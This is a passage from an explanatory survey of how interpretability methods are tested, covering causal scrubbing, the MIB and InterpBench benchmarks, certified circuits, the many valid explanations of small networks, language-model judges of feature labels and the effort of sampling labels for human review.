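Redwood Research tested the standard description of induction heads in a two-layer model, on text where induction is often useful. The description recovered 35% of the performance. After the researchers revised it to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added several other information routes, the score rose to 86%. In a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, two versions of the hypothesis recovered 88% and 84%, but a more detailed version that combined them recovered 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more chances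 to fail, which makes it misleading to compare its score with that of a vaguer one.

Causal scrubbing can also accept a wrong label. If wheels and number plates always appear together in the dataset, the labels "wheels" and "number plates" allow exactly the same swaps. A hypothesis that ignores inhibition may also score too well, because the random replacements remove inhibition that would have hurt performance.

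Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the method, later commented that the team stopped doing interpretability research partly because of the method's low scores. He doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toys, and would rather judge methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that the test had confirmed explanations of small models that do modular arithmetic. Both views fit the results so far, since the successes mostly involve tiny models.

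### Comparing a network with a written program

Researchers can also write out the whole algorithm they think a network uses, then intervene on both the algorithm and the network. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), does this for addition, using a program that adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If researchers force the carry to 0 while the program adds 17 and 25, it outputs 32 instead of 42.

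They then find features in the language model that might store the carry, and copy their values from its run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If the model also answers 32, the two agree. The score is the share of such pairs of sums on which the two agree.

For the carry in addition, the best method reached 65% in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and no method exceeded 44% in Gemma 2 2B. On multiple-choice science questions, the researchers tested for a variable that stores the position of the right answer, and the best scores were 84% and 88%. The lower scores on addition may mean that the methods missed the carry, or that these models don't add by carrying. The second explanation would fit Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along two parallel paths.

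A low score doesn't help researchers choose which program to try next. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* names this as a clear limitation, because researchers who guess the wrong programs may never find the structure that is there.

### Networks whose circuits are already known

None of these tests can show how often a method finds the true circuit, because nobody knows what that circuit is in an ordinary network. One solution is to build networks from known programs. Tracr (2023) does this by compiling a program into the weights of a transformer. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights in these networks are zero and that there is no superposition. A method could do well on these networks and fail on ordinary ones.

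InterpBench therefore trains 86 more realistic transformers to contain known circuits. In 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and in the last it is a simplified version of the names circuit. During training, InterpBench swaps activations between inputs in both the program and the network, and penalises the network when the results differ. It also penalises the network if a swap outside the intended circuit changes the answer, because without this second penalty, other parts of the network helped compute the answer.

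On 16 of these networks, ACDC and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients found the circuits best, with no significant difference between them. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly, probably because training had made the derivatives very small. Earlier comparisons, which mostly relied on circuits that people had found by hand, were less clear. Each network runs only one small algorithm, so a good result here doesn't show that a method would work in a language model that does thousands of things at once.

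Gupta and colleagues suggest that even these known circuits may not be entirely correct, because setting parts outside them to zero changed the output. However, replacing those parts with their average activations did not change it, and Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

Mueller and colleagues trained another network of this kind for the names task and used each method to rank its edges. They scored each ranking by how often a random edge from the circuit ranked above a random edge from outside it. The best method scored 0.81. Testing each edge with a real intervention scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. This is surprising because the other methods only estimate the effects of such interventions. The researchers had used fewer examples for this slow method, and removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing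 many together.

The FIND benchmark tests descriptions instead of circuits. It gives a program a function, and the program must work out what the function does by trying inputs and observing the outputs. Because the correct answer is known, FIND can catch a fluent but wrong description. But the program doesn't have to find the function inside a larger network or show that anything in the network uses it, so a good score isn't evidence for claims about use.

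### Benchmark results on ordinary language models

MIB's other track tests circuits in ordinary language models. It can't compare them with a true circuit, so it measures how well they preserve the model's preference for the right answer. For each method, Mueller and colleagues keep between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and calculate faithfulness f at each size k, with the same ratio that Arora and colleagues used for circuits of neurons. They combine the results in two ways:

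CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk
CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR is higher the more strongly a circuit favours the right answer. CMD measures how far that strength is from the full model's, so 0 is best. If f is 3 at every circuit size, CPR is 3, which looks excellent, but CMD is 2, which is very poor. CMD is the more relevant measure for explaining how the model works.

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall in the original tests. One version had CMD scores between 0.00 and 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes three other teams' attempts to improve on this. One team averaged the scores of four methods, which raised CPR on the names task in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its CMD scores were close to those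 of the best baselines on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 0.45, while the baselines reached 0.09.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) has the highest result since then, with an average CPR of 5.6 on the public leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a single ranking of edges by training on circuits of many sizes.

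This is a large improvement in finding parts that help with the task. But a circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits' outputs favour the right answer far more strongly than the model's do, probably because the circuits leave out parts that favour other answers. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit and mostly reflects large circuits. A random ranking gains about 0.25 because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. They propose a measure that gives small circuits more weight and depends only on whether the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one. On that measure, their method was either the best or close behind integrated gradients.

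### Circuits that stay the same when the examples change

A circuit can score well and still depend on which examples the researchers chose. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this dependence. Their program deletes each example with probability p, runs any circuit-finding method on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a part only if the results give enough statistical confidence that the method would include that part in more than a share τ of such runs. It also leaves out parts for which the runs give inconsistent results.

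The resulting decisions then stay the same, with 99.9% confidence, if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With the usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this gives 0.598 / 0.511 ≈ 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. To cover five changes with the same τ, p would have to be about 0.89. Each run would then use only about a ninth of the examples, which is practical only with large datasets. The largest guarantee the researchers report covers 59 changes.

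In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit for the names task had 58% fewer edges than the ordinary one and was equally accurate. In an image classifier, certification dropped units for hands and wrists from the circuit for digital watches but kept those for watch faces and dials. Certification seems useful for motifs because it removes parts that reflect what the photographs had in common instead of what the network needs.

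The accuracy figures for images are less convincing. Certified circuits recognised 95% of the images, ordinary circuits 83%, and the full network 78%. But the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would score 100% on the crocodile images. On especially difficult photographs, the full network scored 7% and the certified circuits 94%, which suggests that removing the evidence for other classes explains much of the gain.

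A stable result can still be wrong, since a method that makes the same mistake on every sample would pass. The guarantee also covers only a few changed examples, not a new kind of prompt. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on similar sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. But 0.07 is already close to zero, so the drop may reflect the quality of the original circuit more than how well circuits transfer.

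### Several explanations for the same network

Even a stable circuit may not be the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that gave the right answer every time. The circuits had an average of 536 logic-gate interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

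Some of this ambiguity comes from having to decide which activations count as "true". Suppose a unit adds its two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if everything above 0 counts as true and AND if only 2 does, and its activations fit both descriptions equally well.

Interventions didn't solve the problem. The researchers also started from two written algorithms for XOR and looked for parts of the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

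These counts probably exaggerate the problem for circuits, because the researchers required only that a circuit give correct answers. Many of the 85 circuits may contain unnecessary parts, and Wang and colleagues' minimality test would exclude those circuits. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler circuits still left more than one explanation, and nobody has shown that the ambiguity disappears in large models.

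One reply is that a useful explanation doesn't have to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make identical predictions. Likewise, someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. If two explanations predict different results for some input or edit, researchers can test it and discard the explanation whose prediction was wrong.

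This reply works less well for motifs. If each circuit has hundreds of valid interpretations, a program that looks for a motif such as unioning over cases has hundreds of chances to find it in every circuit. The program could report the motif everywhere, even if training had never favoured it. A fair search would have to fix the rules of interpretation beforehand and check how often the program finds the motif in networks built without it.

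### When one language model marks another's labels

Testing labels takes so much work that researchers often use a language model to score them as well as write them. Simulation scoring makes this less circular by checking the second model's predictions against the network's real activations. If a judge only decides whether a label sounds appropriate for some texts, nothing outside the two language models can correct a mistake they share. With Ahmed's renumbered network, for example, a judge that had also memorised the usual order of the classes might well have approved the wrong names.

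Automatic scores agree only partly with human judgement. The best score in Paulo and colleagues' comparison accounts for about half the variation in how people ranked the descriptions (0.69² ≈ 0.48). People also judged the descriptions by the accompanying texts, so if those texts are misleading, people and machines can agree on a wrong label.

A judge can also be correct on a test that covers an easier question than the one that matters. A better judge wouldn't have exposed the uninformative labels on Patel and colleagues' arithmetic graphs, because the test didn't cover the mechanism. For claims about use and computation, it would be safer to have the language model predict the result of an intervention, then check the prediction by intervening on the network.

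### How much checking a sample would take

If people check a random sample of labels, they can estimate how many of the rest are wrong. For an error rate p and a margin of error m, the sample needed for 95% confidence is about

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

If about 20% of labels are wrong and a margin of error of 5 percentage points is acceptable, the sample size n is 246, whether there are 10,000 labels or 30 million. The expert who described neurons for Choi and colleagues took 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, 246 labels would take about 15 hours.

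Reviewers also make mistakes. The crowdworkers in Oikarinen and colleagues' study were wrong about 13% of the time. If reviewers misjudge both good and bad labels at that rate, and 20% of the labels are actually wrong, 28% will appear to be wrong (0.2 × 0.87 + 0.8 × 0.13 = 0.278). Researchers could correct for this by mixing in labels they already know to be right or wrong.

A sample shows how many labels are wrong but not which ones, and this matters more for circuits than for single features. If 5% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a circuit with 20 labelled parts has only a 36% chance of having no errors. Anyone relying on a particular circuit should therefore check all its labels, which would take a little over an hour at the same pace, plus the time for interventions.

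Reviewing whole attribution graphs takes much longer. For a collection of 1,000 graphs, the same margin requires a sample of about 200. If checking a graph takes as long as annotating one, which is one to two hours, reviewing the sample would take 200 to 400 hours, or 5 to 10 working weeks.

A random sample can also miss a type of circuit on which the labels nearly always fail. If arithmetic makes up 2% of the prompts, a sample of 246 labels will include only about five from arithmetic circuits. To get a reliable estimate for each of ten types of task, people would have to check about 2,460 labels, which would take roughly 150 hours.
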